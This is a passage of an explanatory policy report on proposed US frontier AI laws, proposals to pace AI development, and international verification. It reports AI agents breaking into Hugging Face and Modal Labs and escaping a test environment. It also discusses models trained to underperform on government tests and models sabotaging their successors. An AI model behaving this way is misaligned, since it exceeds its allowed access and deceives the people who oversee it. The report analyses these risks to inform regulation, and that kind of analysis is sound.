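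The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covered developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and divided them into three levels. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years counted as "large", and had to publish a safety framework and hire a yearly auditor. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period counted as "very large", and government-licensed organisations would assess whether their safeguards were adequate. An assessor could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. This gave assessors a reason to be strict, which Anthropic's draft did not.

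Under the July text, safeguards were adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This puts proportionality into the law, but it is a weak test for a very useful model. A model that would save 1,000 lives through better medicine and cause 900 deaths through attacks would pass, even if a cheap filter could have prevented 800 of those deaths. A better test would also depend on whether the developer could reduce the risk further at a reasonable cost.

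Under the July bill, the regulator could suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. The regulator could raise the bill's thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them, so Congress would have had to pass another law to cover smaller models that became dangerous.

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It goes furthest in putting the burden of proof on developers, since they could not release an advanced model without approval. Independent organisations would do the testing, so the quality of the licence would depend on their work, as the FAA's approval of the 737 MAX depended on the work of Boeing's employees. Independent testers should do better than a manufacturer's own staff, provided that the companies they assess do not choose them for their leniency.

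Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It is the only one whose evaluators would work for the government, and they would test models both before internal use and before release. Testing before internal use would cover the stage at which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, whereas a licence for public release would not. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders, and would let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow. It is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties.

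The SAFE AI Act's timetable is its main weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. In the meantime, the government could halt a model without having its own evaluators to determine which models to halt. The July version of the FRONTIER Act was somewhat faster, with detailed rules due 180 days after enactment and most developers' frameworks and audits due after a year. The SAFE AI Act is also still a discussion draft that its sponsors have not yet introduced. Bills lapse if they have not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts will probably have to reintroduce theirs.

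### Should federal law override state law?

Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, has been the most contested part of these proposals. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework will help consumers and industry only if it replaces state rules, because a patchwork is costly and confusing. OpenAI also wants a single national framework for frontier safety, but would let states legislate on matters such as protecting children.

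The three state laws are so similar that a company can reuse most of the safety framework it writes for one state in the others. The patchwork therefore burdens frontier developers less than the argument against it suggests. That argument is stronger when applied to the power to block a model, because a developer might find it hard to withdraw a model from one state alone, so a single state could end up deciding for the whole country.

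Overriding state laws also removes a fallback if the federal law proves too weak. Bullock called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged that its sweeping three-year preemption made it worse than no law. The July FRONTIER Act narrowed the preemption to new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. ARI still objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, adding that whistleblowers would have had no way to report violations.

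In September, Senate negotiators discussed a draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Two days after that report, ARI and other groups asked the Senate to set a minimum standard and let states exceed it. None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling".

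### Capture by large companies

Critics fear that established companies will shape any licensing system to suit themselves. These companies can lend experts to the agency, propose standards that they already meet, and withstand delays that would ruin a newcomer. OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to influence the law that would govern them, and Anthropic's draft was much more favorable to developers than the company's public framework.

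The usual reply is to apply the strictest rules only to the biggest companies. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes the bill as a "risk-based" framework, and its highest level would have exempted almost every start-up. But a developer had to exceed both the revenue and the spending thresholds to reach that level, so a new laboratory that spent $20 billion on AI in three years and earned $3 billion would have avoided the licensed assessors, however dangerous its model. Letting the government choose the evaluators, as Anthropic proposed in June, reduces the danger of capture without giving up the safety that is lost by exempting newcomers.

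### Political favouritism

An official who can block a model can also punish a company that has displeased the president or reward one that has donated to a campaign. Anthropic has particular reason to worry about this after its disputes with the Trump administration. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks the company worries more about having rules enforced against itself than about whether the government can enforce them against everyone.

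Requiring officials to state their grounds, treat companies equally and hear appeals quickly reduces the danger of favouritism, though a company that wins its appeal after two months has still lost two months of sales. More importantly, the government has already restricted models and approved releases without a frontier AI law. A statute that required officials to give reasons and defend them in court might leave them less room for favouritism than they have now. This supports a well-drafted power to block models, but not a licence that an official could withhold without explanation.

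### Agencies without enough staff

CAISI's budget was $15 million when Trahan and Obernolte released their June draft, which would have raised it to $100 million a year, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). A developer at the FRONTIER Act's highest level spends at least $3.3 billion a year on AI. The proposed budget would be about 3% of that minimum, and the current one is less than 0.5%.

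A law can assign new duties without providing the people to carry them out. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* observes that the July bill gave most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, an office the bill created in one line of its definitions. The Under Secretary would have had 180 days to write the rules.

Supporters can reply that the job is smaller than it looks, because only a few companies build frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, at this scale, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from scratch. Congress could also let CAISI pay more than normal government salaries, as the June draft would have done. But if a licence requirement starts before the agency has its staff, harmless models will be delayed, and officials will be under pressure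 to approve models they have barely examined.

### Models beyond recall

None of these powers can recall an open-weight model once it has been released. A government could order websites to stop offering it, which would deter casual users, but anyone who had already downloaded it could keep using it and pass on copies. Critics add that strict American rules might only push users towards open models from abroad.

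The July FRONTIER Act dealt with part of this by treating publishing a model's weights as a "substantial modification" that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. That is the right time to reassess, because the company's filters no longer apply once the weights are public. Published weights also can't be withdrawn, so there is a good case for putting the burden of proof on the developer at that point, even if the government bears it for other releases.

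American law can do much less about a model that a foreign company publishes. But if domestic models are ahead, restricting them may still give hospitals, software companies and public health agencies some time to prepare.

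## Limiting the speed of AI development

A government that blocks one dangerous model may face a more capable one a few months later, and the developer may have used the blocked model to build it. Some researchers, executives and legislators therefore want to limit how soon anyone develops AI above a given capability, an approach they call pacing.

Under pacing, companies keep improving their models, but more slowly. A permanent ban forbids some kind of AI altogether, and a temporary pause stops all improvement until a certain date or event. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause in advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has clear rules. Its definition of superintelligence includes systems that match human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which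 might cover models already on sale. Delaying a model's release only keeps it from the public. For example, Anthropic could keep using Claude Mythos Preview internally during the nine weeks before it released a similar model.

Some proposals fall between these policies. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’* (Nolan, 2025) reports on an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is reliably safe and controllable. This ban would amount to a long pause if researchers eventually met that condition.

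### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and Modal Labs. A week later, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, they asked the US government to back an international effort to build technical and policy tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the tools are for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. The employees did not ask for one yet.

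SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of that day's list, has 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures by 2 August. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, and staff at Google and Meta.

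OpenAI also supported the idea as a company. In a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it predicted that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, usually argues for faster progress, but said after the Hugging Face attack that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare.

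Companies that hold this view still have reason not to slow down on their own, because rivals would pull ahead. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause for the same reason. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. A government could resolve it by applying the same limit to everyone, but that would also help the current leaders stay ahead.

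Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan responded with the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would have the federal government track how much AI systems are improving AI. The act would not slow AI development, but any later limit would need such measurements.

### A temporary pause

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 5 August, proposes four ways for the US government to slow frontier AI development. Four members of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, wrote it with a fifth co-author. They call their ideas tentative and say they spent less than a week on them. They would start with the simplest proposal and move to better but more difficult ones. All four depend on auditors with extensive access inside AI companies.

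The simplest way to limit the speed of AI development is to temporarily ban companies from improving frontier models, including models they use only internally. A regulator could require each company to use all its computing power to run models for outside customers. Auditors would then measure what the chips are doing, so they would not have to judge whether an experiment made a model more capable.

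A company could evade this by disguising a training run as work for a customer. It could also keep improving the tools and instructions around a finished model, which takes little computing.

During a pause on training, customers would keep every model already on sale. Service might get faster or cheaper, since the chips that had been training new models would run existing ones instead. But customers would miss out on the improvements from further training, and safety researchers would lose the computing they need for experiments. Lifland and colleagues therefore see the pause as a stopgap until a rule that allows some training is ready.

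### Minimum shares of computing

Their second option sets minimum shares for two uses of a company's computing power. At least 70% might have to go to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research that the company publishes. A company with 100,000 chips could then use at most 5,000 to make its models more capable.

A company could cheat by labeling capability research as safety research, and the two are hard to tell apart. The publication rule is meant to make this unprofitable, because a company that uses its safety share to find a better training method pays for all the computing while its competitors get the method free.

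But publication can make the safety work less useful. Researchers learn most by experimenting on a company's best models, and the company won't want to use those models for safety work if it must publish the code. Lifland and colleagues would exempt some material, such as code that reveals a model's design. They would also start the safety share at about 5%, so that little harm is done if companies use all of it for capability research, and raise it once the rules work.

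A limit set as a fixed percentage of a company's computing becomes less strict as the company buys more chips. For example, a company that now uses 60% of its computing for capability research (an invented figure) would have to cut that amount twelvefold to meet a 5% limit. If its total computing then doubled every year, the amount used for research would return to today's level in about three years and seven months. Better algorithms would shorten that time.

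Lifland and colleagues want the government to test the companies' internal models and adjust the shares if progress is too fast. This gives a company a reason to train its models to do badly on the tests. They think auditors could catch this by training the models further on research tasks, which tends to bring out a hidden ability, and by having AI systems search the company's records for signs that it trained the models to do badly.

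The benefits that continue are large, because most computing would serve customers. New models would still arrive, though less often.

### Only older models for research

The third option limits which models can help build their successors. A company could use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors would check the model's age, which is easy, and whether a particular task counts as AI research, which is harder.

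This rule slows development more when AI is improving faster. On the TasteVal measure, the efficiency with which leading models choose experiments has recently doubled every three months, compared with every 14 months before. The table shows how many times less efficient the permitted model would be than the newest one:

| Waiting period | If efficiency doubles every 3 months | If it doubles every 14 months |
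|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.1 | 1.02 |
| 60 days | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 90 days | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 9 months | 8.0 | 1.6 |

Someone who doubts that AI will soon accelerate its own development can therefore accept the rule, since it would have little downside if they are right. The public would also get new models before the company's own researchers could use them, which reverses the usual order.

Anthropic has adopted a mild version of this option. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, while Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. On the figures above, a 14-day wait would barely slow development, though it gives the company time for tests.

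In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Ben Lorica (2026), who writes about the AI industry, doubts that public use reveals much about the danger of giving a model access to a company's research tools. He is right that a chatbot's customers would not discover whether it sabotages training runs, but the rule would still delay when a model capable of sabotage could work on its own successor.

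A California bill introduced on 7 December shows how companies might evade both of the last two options. SB 27 would cap the share of computing that the largest developers use for frontier research and impose a waiting period, both from April 2027. The text leaves the percentage and the length blank. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, but list several loopholes:

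- Models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP are exempt, and a new small model may already be better at research than the older large ones the rule allows.
- A start-up could use a developer's newest model for AI research and pass the results back.
- Each developer could choose how to count its computing, and so pick the method that makes its research share look smallest.
- Independent checks of the reported shares would begin 18 months after the cap.

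In August, the group recommended choosing either a cap on computing shares or a waiting period. It now thinks the two work well together, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period matters most after AI has automated research. Mowshowitz (2026) also endorses SB 27 in *RTFB*, but would not have done so a year earlier for fear that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively.

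### A ceiling on assessed risk

The fourth option limits danger directly, while the first three limit speed, which is only a rough guide to danger. Several outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work over the coming period causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The government would average these estimates and require the company to keep the average below a ceiling, for example 1% a month.

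That figure comes from a series of guesses. Lifland and colleagues suppose that, at full speed, going from AI that automates all coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. They also suppose that good regulation could cut that risk to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. With three leading companies, that works out at roughly 1% a month for each.

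A constant risk of 1% a month sounds small, but over a year it compounds to

1 - (1 - 0.01)^12 ≈ 11.4%

If the companies' risks are independent, the totals grow as follows:

| Time at the ceiling | One company | Three companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 12 months | 11.4% | 30.4% |
| 24 months | 21.4% | 51.5% |
| 60 months | 45.3% | 83.6% |

A monthly ceiling on risk needs a limit on total risk as well, because otherwise it can allow the more dangerous of two plans and forbid the safer one. Under a 1% ceiling, a company could run a 1% risk every month for 24 months, a total risk of 21.4%, but could not run a 2% monthly risk for six months and then stop, a total of 11.4%. If the government limited the total across all companies to 5%, one company could work at the 1% ceiling for about five months, and three could do so at the same time for less than two.

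Lifland and colleagues admit that their ceiling is enormously high. They point out that US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Spread evenly over a month, a 1% risk is about 14,000 times that hourly rate. They chose this ceiling because they think the United States could achieve it alone, not because anyone should find it acceptable.

A company would evade this rule by persuading the assessors that its models are safe, or by withholding bad news from them. A small deception would be enough, because nobody can yet distinguish a monthly risk of 0.5%, which comes to about 6% a year, from one of 2%, which comes to about 22%. The METR risk report that Lifland and colleagues cite as an existing example gives no numerical estimates. An official could also pressure the assessors to punish a disfavoured company, which is harder to do with a rule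 about chips.

If the assessments were good, a risk ceiling would preserve more of AI's benefits than the other options. A company could develop a more capable model as soon as it had a strong case that the model was safe, and it would have a reason to choose safer methods even if they were less efficient. A company that caught a model trying to sabotage its successor would have to deal with that model, whereas a computing cap would allow the company to keep using it. Lifland and colleagues therefore regard a risk ceiling as the ideal but expect it to take the longest to prepare.

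### Growth limits in the SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies, is the first bill in Congress to directly address the pace of AI development, according to Hashim and colleagues. It would let CAISI require developers to set and keep to limits on either how fast their models' capabilities grow or what goes into developing the models.

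Suppose CAISI chose a measure of capability that now doubles every three months and allowed it to double only once a year. After a year, the best permitted model would score twice as high as today's, instead of 16 times as high. This rule limits capability itself, which is what people worry about. But as with any capability threshold, the test result comes only after the model exists, by which time somebody could steal it or use it in secret.

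A limit on inputs, such as computing power or the number of AI agents doing research, applies before a model exists that could be stolen. But, like a compute threshold, it weakens as training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed for a given result halves every eight months, a developer with a fixed amount of computing can do the equivalent of 2.8 times as much training after a year. CAISI would probably need both an input limit to stop dangerous training runs and capability tests to show when to tighten that limit.

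The draft would also let CAISI require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues interpret as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The effect of such a requirement would depend heavily on what counts as "meaningful". If agents propose 10,000 changes a day and ten people must approve them, each person has less than 30 seconds per change, yet the company could truthfully report that humans had approved everything.

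### Aguirre's case against building it at all

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that society should not build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence, because such systems would take power from people instead of giving it to them. He rejects the assumption behind pacing, which is that people will eventually build AI more capable than themselves and should take longer to do it.

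Aguirre argues that governments should mainly prohibit a runaway process that leads to superintelligence, and should define what is prohibited as clearly as possible. The powerful general systems that already exist have many legitimate uses, so governments should manage them with more flexible rules instead of prohibiting them. The prohibition would have to be international, since a company could otherwise move to another country.

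He would enforce it through hardware. Anyone can copy software, but the chips for advanced AI are scarce, expensive and easy to count. Manufacturers could build in security features that reveal a chip's location or cap the size of a cluster by limiting which other chips it can connect to. A chip could also require a new licence after a set number of operations, so an authority could switch off a model by refusing to renew the licence. Another feature could limit how fast a model runs.

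These controls would be harder to evade than rules that rely on companies' own reports, but they would take years to reach most chips in use. They would also be less effective if researchers learned to build dangerous systems with less computing power. Many people would also not want a government to have the power to switch off any large model.

The choice between pacing and prohibition depends largely on whether more time would make superintelligence safe. Pacing gets the benefits at much lower risk if researchers could solve the problem with an extra year or two, but otherwise it only postpones the disaster. Someone who finds a 40% chance of takeover intolerable also has good reason to prefer Aguirre's prohibition, provided countries could enforce it.

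### Can a law define self-improvement?

Lorica, who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely and is wary of new regulation, objects that a law cannot pause recursive self-improvement without defining it. Lawmakers would have to decide whether a company breaks the rule when a coding agent tidies up its training software, or when the agent runs the experiments and picks the best result. Almost every AI company now uses agents to tidy up its training software, so a broad definition would stop ordinary programming, while a narrow one would be easy to avoid.

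This is a serious problem for a ban on self-improvement and for any waiting period that applies only to AI research. It matters much less for a cap on computing or a limit on capability growth, because neither depends on who or what does the research. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggests having analysts list the automated research activities most likely to cause severe risks and set a threshold for each, so that a law would not need a single definition of self-improvement. Analysts would still have to agree on the list, and companies would move work into activities not on it.

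### Stockpiled chips and ideas

A slowdown could make later progress more sudden. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* asks whether computing power that accumulates during a pause would create a dangerous "overhang". If companies stop training for two years but keep doubling their number of chips each year, they will restart with four times as many. Researchers will also have had two years to think of better methods. The first model after the pause could then be a much larger step than any developers had tested before, and pacing is meant to prevent such jumps.

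Using the chips to serve customers doesn't remove the overhang, since a company could switch them back to training. A regulator could reduce the danger by lifting the limits gradually, for instance by raising the research share from 5% to 10% and testing the resulting models before raising it again. A bound on capability growth would help for the same reason. Lifland and colleagues expect a purely American slowdown to last only about a year, which leaves less time for chips to pile up. The objection therefore applies much more strongly to a long pause that ends on a fixed date than to limits that loosen in steps.

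### Rivals and delayed benefits

If American companies slow down, Chinese ones may catch up. Amodei wants a legal limit on speed but calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly for this reason. Lifland and colleagues put the American lead at four to eight months, but they estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and methods. The United States could speed up again if it was about to lose its lead.

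Supporters of pacing also argue that American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign governments. If China can steal a model soon after an American company trains it, racing ahead gains little, and a slower pace might even lengthen the American lead if companies used the time to improve security. This is plausible, but the estimate that the lead is a year also comes from people who favour pacing, and it is much too uncertain to justify a slowdown that uses up the whole year.

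Delay also harms people who need what better AI could produce. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine as much as he hopes, some patients will die because of a one-year delay. Supporters of pacing reply that people have hardly begun to use existing models. IFP proposes that companies move computing power and staff from risky research into new applications or safety work once automated research crosses a threshold. Hospitals and laboratories could then benefit more from current models, but not from discoveries that would require a better one.

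Slowing AI development delays its benefits, which is a reason not to slow it before the danger justifies doing so. Lifland and colleagues are confident that aggressive pacing should begin by the time companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. In August, their central estimates of when that would happen ranged from 2027 to 2030, and they disagreed about whether aggressive pacing should begin immediately. They all wanted immediate trials of milder limits, especially a published safety share of 5% to 20%. Such a trial would delay few benefits and show whether auditors can check how a company uses its chips before anything important depends on those checks.

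## Coordination between countries

A limit on AI development in one country achieves little if the work moves to another. That risk depends on what the rule applies to. The EU's strictest duties apply to models on the European market, so a developer that trains in Texas must still comply if it wants European customers. A cap on internal research applies only where the research happens, so a company could escape it by moving its training runs abroad. That would take time, because a frontier laboratory needs tens of thousands of chips, a large supply of electricity and staff willing to emigrate. A government that controls chip exports could also stop the hardware from leaving.

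Strict rules at home can even slow foreign rivals if those rivals learn from the restricted companies. Lifland and colleagues point out that a slowdown in the United States would leave Chinese developers with weaker American models to distill and worse methods to steal.

A domestic limit on AI development in the leading country gives everyone more time, but the leader will find the limit harder to keep as its lead shrinks, unless the follower accepts one too. Suppose, using invented figures, that the leader makes ten steps of progress a year. The follower makes four steps through its own research and copies six of the leader's, so it keeps pace. If the leader slows to five steps and the follower copies three of them, the follower makes seven steps a year. That is slower than before, but fast enough to erase a six-step lead in three years.

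### Why two countries may both race

Imagine that two countries, A and B, each choose between restraint, meaning strict limits on the most dangerous AI, and racing. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each country:

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 4 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A races | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 each |

If B restrains itself, A gets 4 from restraint and 5 from racing. If B races, A gets 0 from restraint and 1 from racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1, although each would have gotten 4 if both had shown restraint.

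Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 3, because an AI system that escapes its operators would harm the winner as well. Against a restrained rival, restraint now pays 4 and racing pays 3, so neither country wants to break an agreement that both are keeping. Against a racing rival, though, racing is still better. If A thinks B will restrain itself with probability p, A should do the same when

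4p > 3p + (1 - p)

which is true when p is above 50%. In this version of the game, countries that trust each other can both stop racing, and countries that don't will race even though neither gains by it.

The legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. This is true only if each country values racing alone less than mutual restraint. A president who expects to lose control of a superintelligence would value racing alone far less, while one who expects permanent military superiority might value it more. Governments that disagree about cooperation may therefore disagree partly about how dangerous AI is to the country that builds it, and better evidence on loss of control could change what they think is in their interest.

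### What verification adds

Inspections can partly replace trust. Suppose they catch a racing country with probability q, early enough for the other country to start racing too, so that both end up with 1. If racing alone is worth 5, a country that cheats a faithful partner can expect 5 - 4q. That is less than the 4 it gets from restraint once q is above 25%. The next table shows how confident a country must be in its rival before restraint becomes the better choice:

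| Chance of catching a racer in time | Confidence needed if racing alone is worth 5 | Confidence needed if it is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No confidence is enough | 50% |
| 25% | No confidence is enough | 33% |
| 50% | 33% | 20% |
| 90% | 4% | 3% |

With good inspections, a country can accept limits even if it thinks its rival will probably cheat, because it will usually discover the cheating before it has lost much. But inspections are useless if inspectors discover a secret project only after it has succeeded.

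Inspections can also wrongly accuse a country that is complying. If the chance of this is 5% each year, the chance of at least one false accusation in ten years is about 40%. An agreement that ended at the first accusation would probably not last long, so countries need a way to settle disputes.

Friedman's more basic objection, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, is that monitoring can reveal a violation but cannot give a state a reason to keep accepting the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. The example supports this point, because if a new government values racing alone at 8 instead of 5, inspections must catch more than 57% of cheating to deter it, instead of 25%. Friedman adds that verification always requires each side to trust the first declarations of computing power, the monitoring equipment and the inspectors. Verification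 is still worth having because it reduces the trust a deal needs, but it has to improve as the gain from cheating grows.

### From shared tests to a treaty

Countries can cooperate without a treaty. The forms below run from the weakest to the strongest:

| Form of cooperation | What countries do | What existed in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared tests | Examine the same models and compare methods | Joint exercises among national AI institutes |
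| Incident alerts | Warn each other about serious failures and attacks | A promise in the Paris Call |
| Common thresholds | Apply duties to the same models | Different compute thresholds in Europe, South Korea and the United States |
| Mutual recognition | Accept each other's test results | Nothing for frontier models |
| Agreed red lines | Forbid the same uses or systems | A US-Chinese statement about nuclear weapons |
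| Treaty with inspections | Let outsiders check that they comply | Drafts by researchers |

Much of this coordination began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there on the risks of frontier AI. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement. India held the AI Impact Summit a year later. The agenda had widened from safety to investment and adoption, as the change of names suggests. That brought in more countries but left less time for the dangers that prompted the first meeting. The most useful product of the summits may be the *International AI Safety Report*, which gives governments a shared account of the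 evidence.

The network of national AI institutes, which started in November 2024, does more technical work. Its ten founding members included the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya, but not China. Members have tested models jointly, which helps them find out why two laboratories get different results from the same system. They still depend on developers for access to models. Britain's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to tomsmilton's *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, and the EU waited months for access.

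Incident alerts take little effort to send and could prevent a good deal of harm, since a country that learns how agents escaped one company's test environment can check its own companies for the same weakness. Few governments are ready to send them. Qiao and colleagues examined 24 countries using public information up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

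Common thresholds would spare companies some confusion, since the EU's compute threshold is a tenth of California's.

Countries could save time by recognising each other's evaluations. If five countries each required their own four-week evaluation and a developer went through them one after another, users in the last country would get a useful model 16 weeks later than they would with a single recognised evaluation. However, developers might then take every model to the most lenient country. Governments could guard against this by recognising only evaluators that meet a common standard and keeping the right to test a model again. Aviation authorities do something similar when they accept each other's aircraft certificates.

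Red lines are harder to agree on because they require countries to give something up. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement included no inspections and didn't require either country to stop any work it wanted to do. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people asked governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026.

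The United Nations' measures are among the weaker ones on this list, but it includes nearly every country. The General Assembly has passed resolutions on safe AI and on helping countries build their own capacity, and has created a scientific panel and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. None of these can impose obligations on companies or countries. On 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. The EU took a little over eight months to amend one AI law among 27 members that already shared a parliament. A year is therefore very short for a binding agreement among more than 190 countries, but it could be long enough to set up a system of incident alerts.

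### The Paris Call and its missing signatories

The strongest recent statement on international coordination is the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. The Dutch government published its text on Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier models alone. They also describe reliable AI as a driver of economic and scientific progress and commit to making advanced AI widely available.

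Six countries, including France and Canada, signed Macron's Paris Call, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that they promised shutdown mechanisms, but that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the Call is too weak. The Call commits signatories to outside testing only "where appropriate", and it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

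The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The two countries matter most because their companies build nearly all frontier models. A company that has signed can also cite Google's absence as a reason to back out of promises that become burdensome, just as developers have used competition to justify weakening their own safety frameworks. Still, a small group can start exchanging alerts and test results without waiting for everyone, which would give other countries a reason to join.

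Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only after a crisis. The July attack on Hugging Face was a small test of this idea. Four months later, neither the United States nor China had joined the Paris Call, so a crisis large enough to persuade them might be too harmful to wait for. Governments can at least prepare agreements before a crisis so that they don't have to write them during one.

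### What China, the United States and Europe want

China's official proposals include a Global AI Governance Initiative, an action plan and a new body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) describes these and recommends a system centred on the United Nations. It also criticises export controls and "technological blockades", which it says could weaken the countries that impose them and leave less room for cooperation. Contributors to the report included Alibaba, Tencent and ZTE, Chinese technology companies with an obvious interest in ending those controls.

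A year later, the same programme was more practical. Qiao and colleagues want countries to produce test results that others can review, check whether developers keep their safety promises, and respond to incidents together. They also want coordinated rules for agents and open models, and help for countries with less expertise. They say they do not speak for any country. Their report leaves out military uses of AI, which would be among the hardest subjects in any US-Chinese agreement. It treats crime, false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing concerns, and lists catastrophic risks among those that need further assessment. A Chinese negotiator who shared this view might accept joint work on cyberattacks well before a limit on superintelligence.

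The US government has rejected the kind of framework China prefers. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States opposed efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for resisting Chinese influence in international organisations. This makes a direct agreement between the two governments more feasible than a UN regulator.

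European governments have focused on steps that don't require a new global body. According to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*, President Emmanuel Macron listed three priorities after the Paris talks: independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents and accountability for developers. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so it is a better place than the Paris Call to find out what they would accept.

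### How to check chips and data centres

Inspectors cannot tell whether an AI is safe by looking at the data centre that houses it, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) focuses on the computing power used in training, which is easier to measure. Countries could start by counting chips. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a handful of factories produce nearly all of them. A register could record each chip as it leaves the factory, and inspectors could then visit data centres to confirm that the chips are where their owners say they are.

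Such visits could begin at once, but they require each country to let foreigners into sensitive buildings. The alternative is to verify a chip's location remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives ten milliseconds after the message was sent shows that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. This could reveal that a chip registered in Singapore is now in another part of Asia, but not what it is being used for.

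Checking what chips do is harder because each side wants to protect its models and its customers' data. *If you can't trust, then verify* explains a draft scheme by Naci Cankaya, a researcher at MATS Research, that works as follows:

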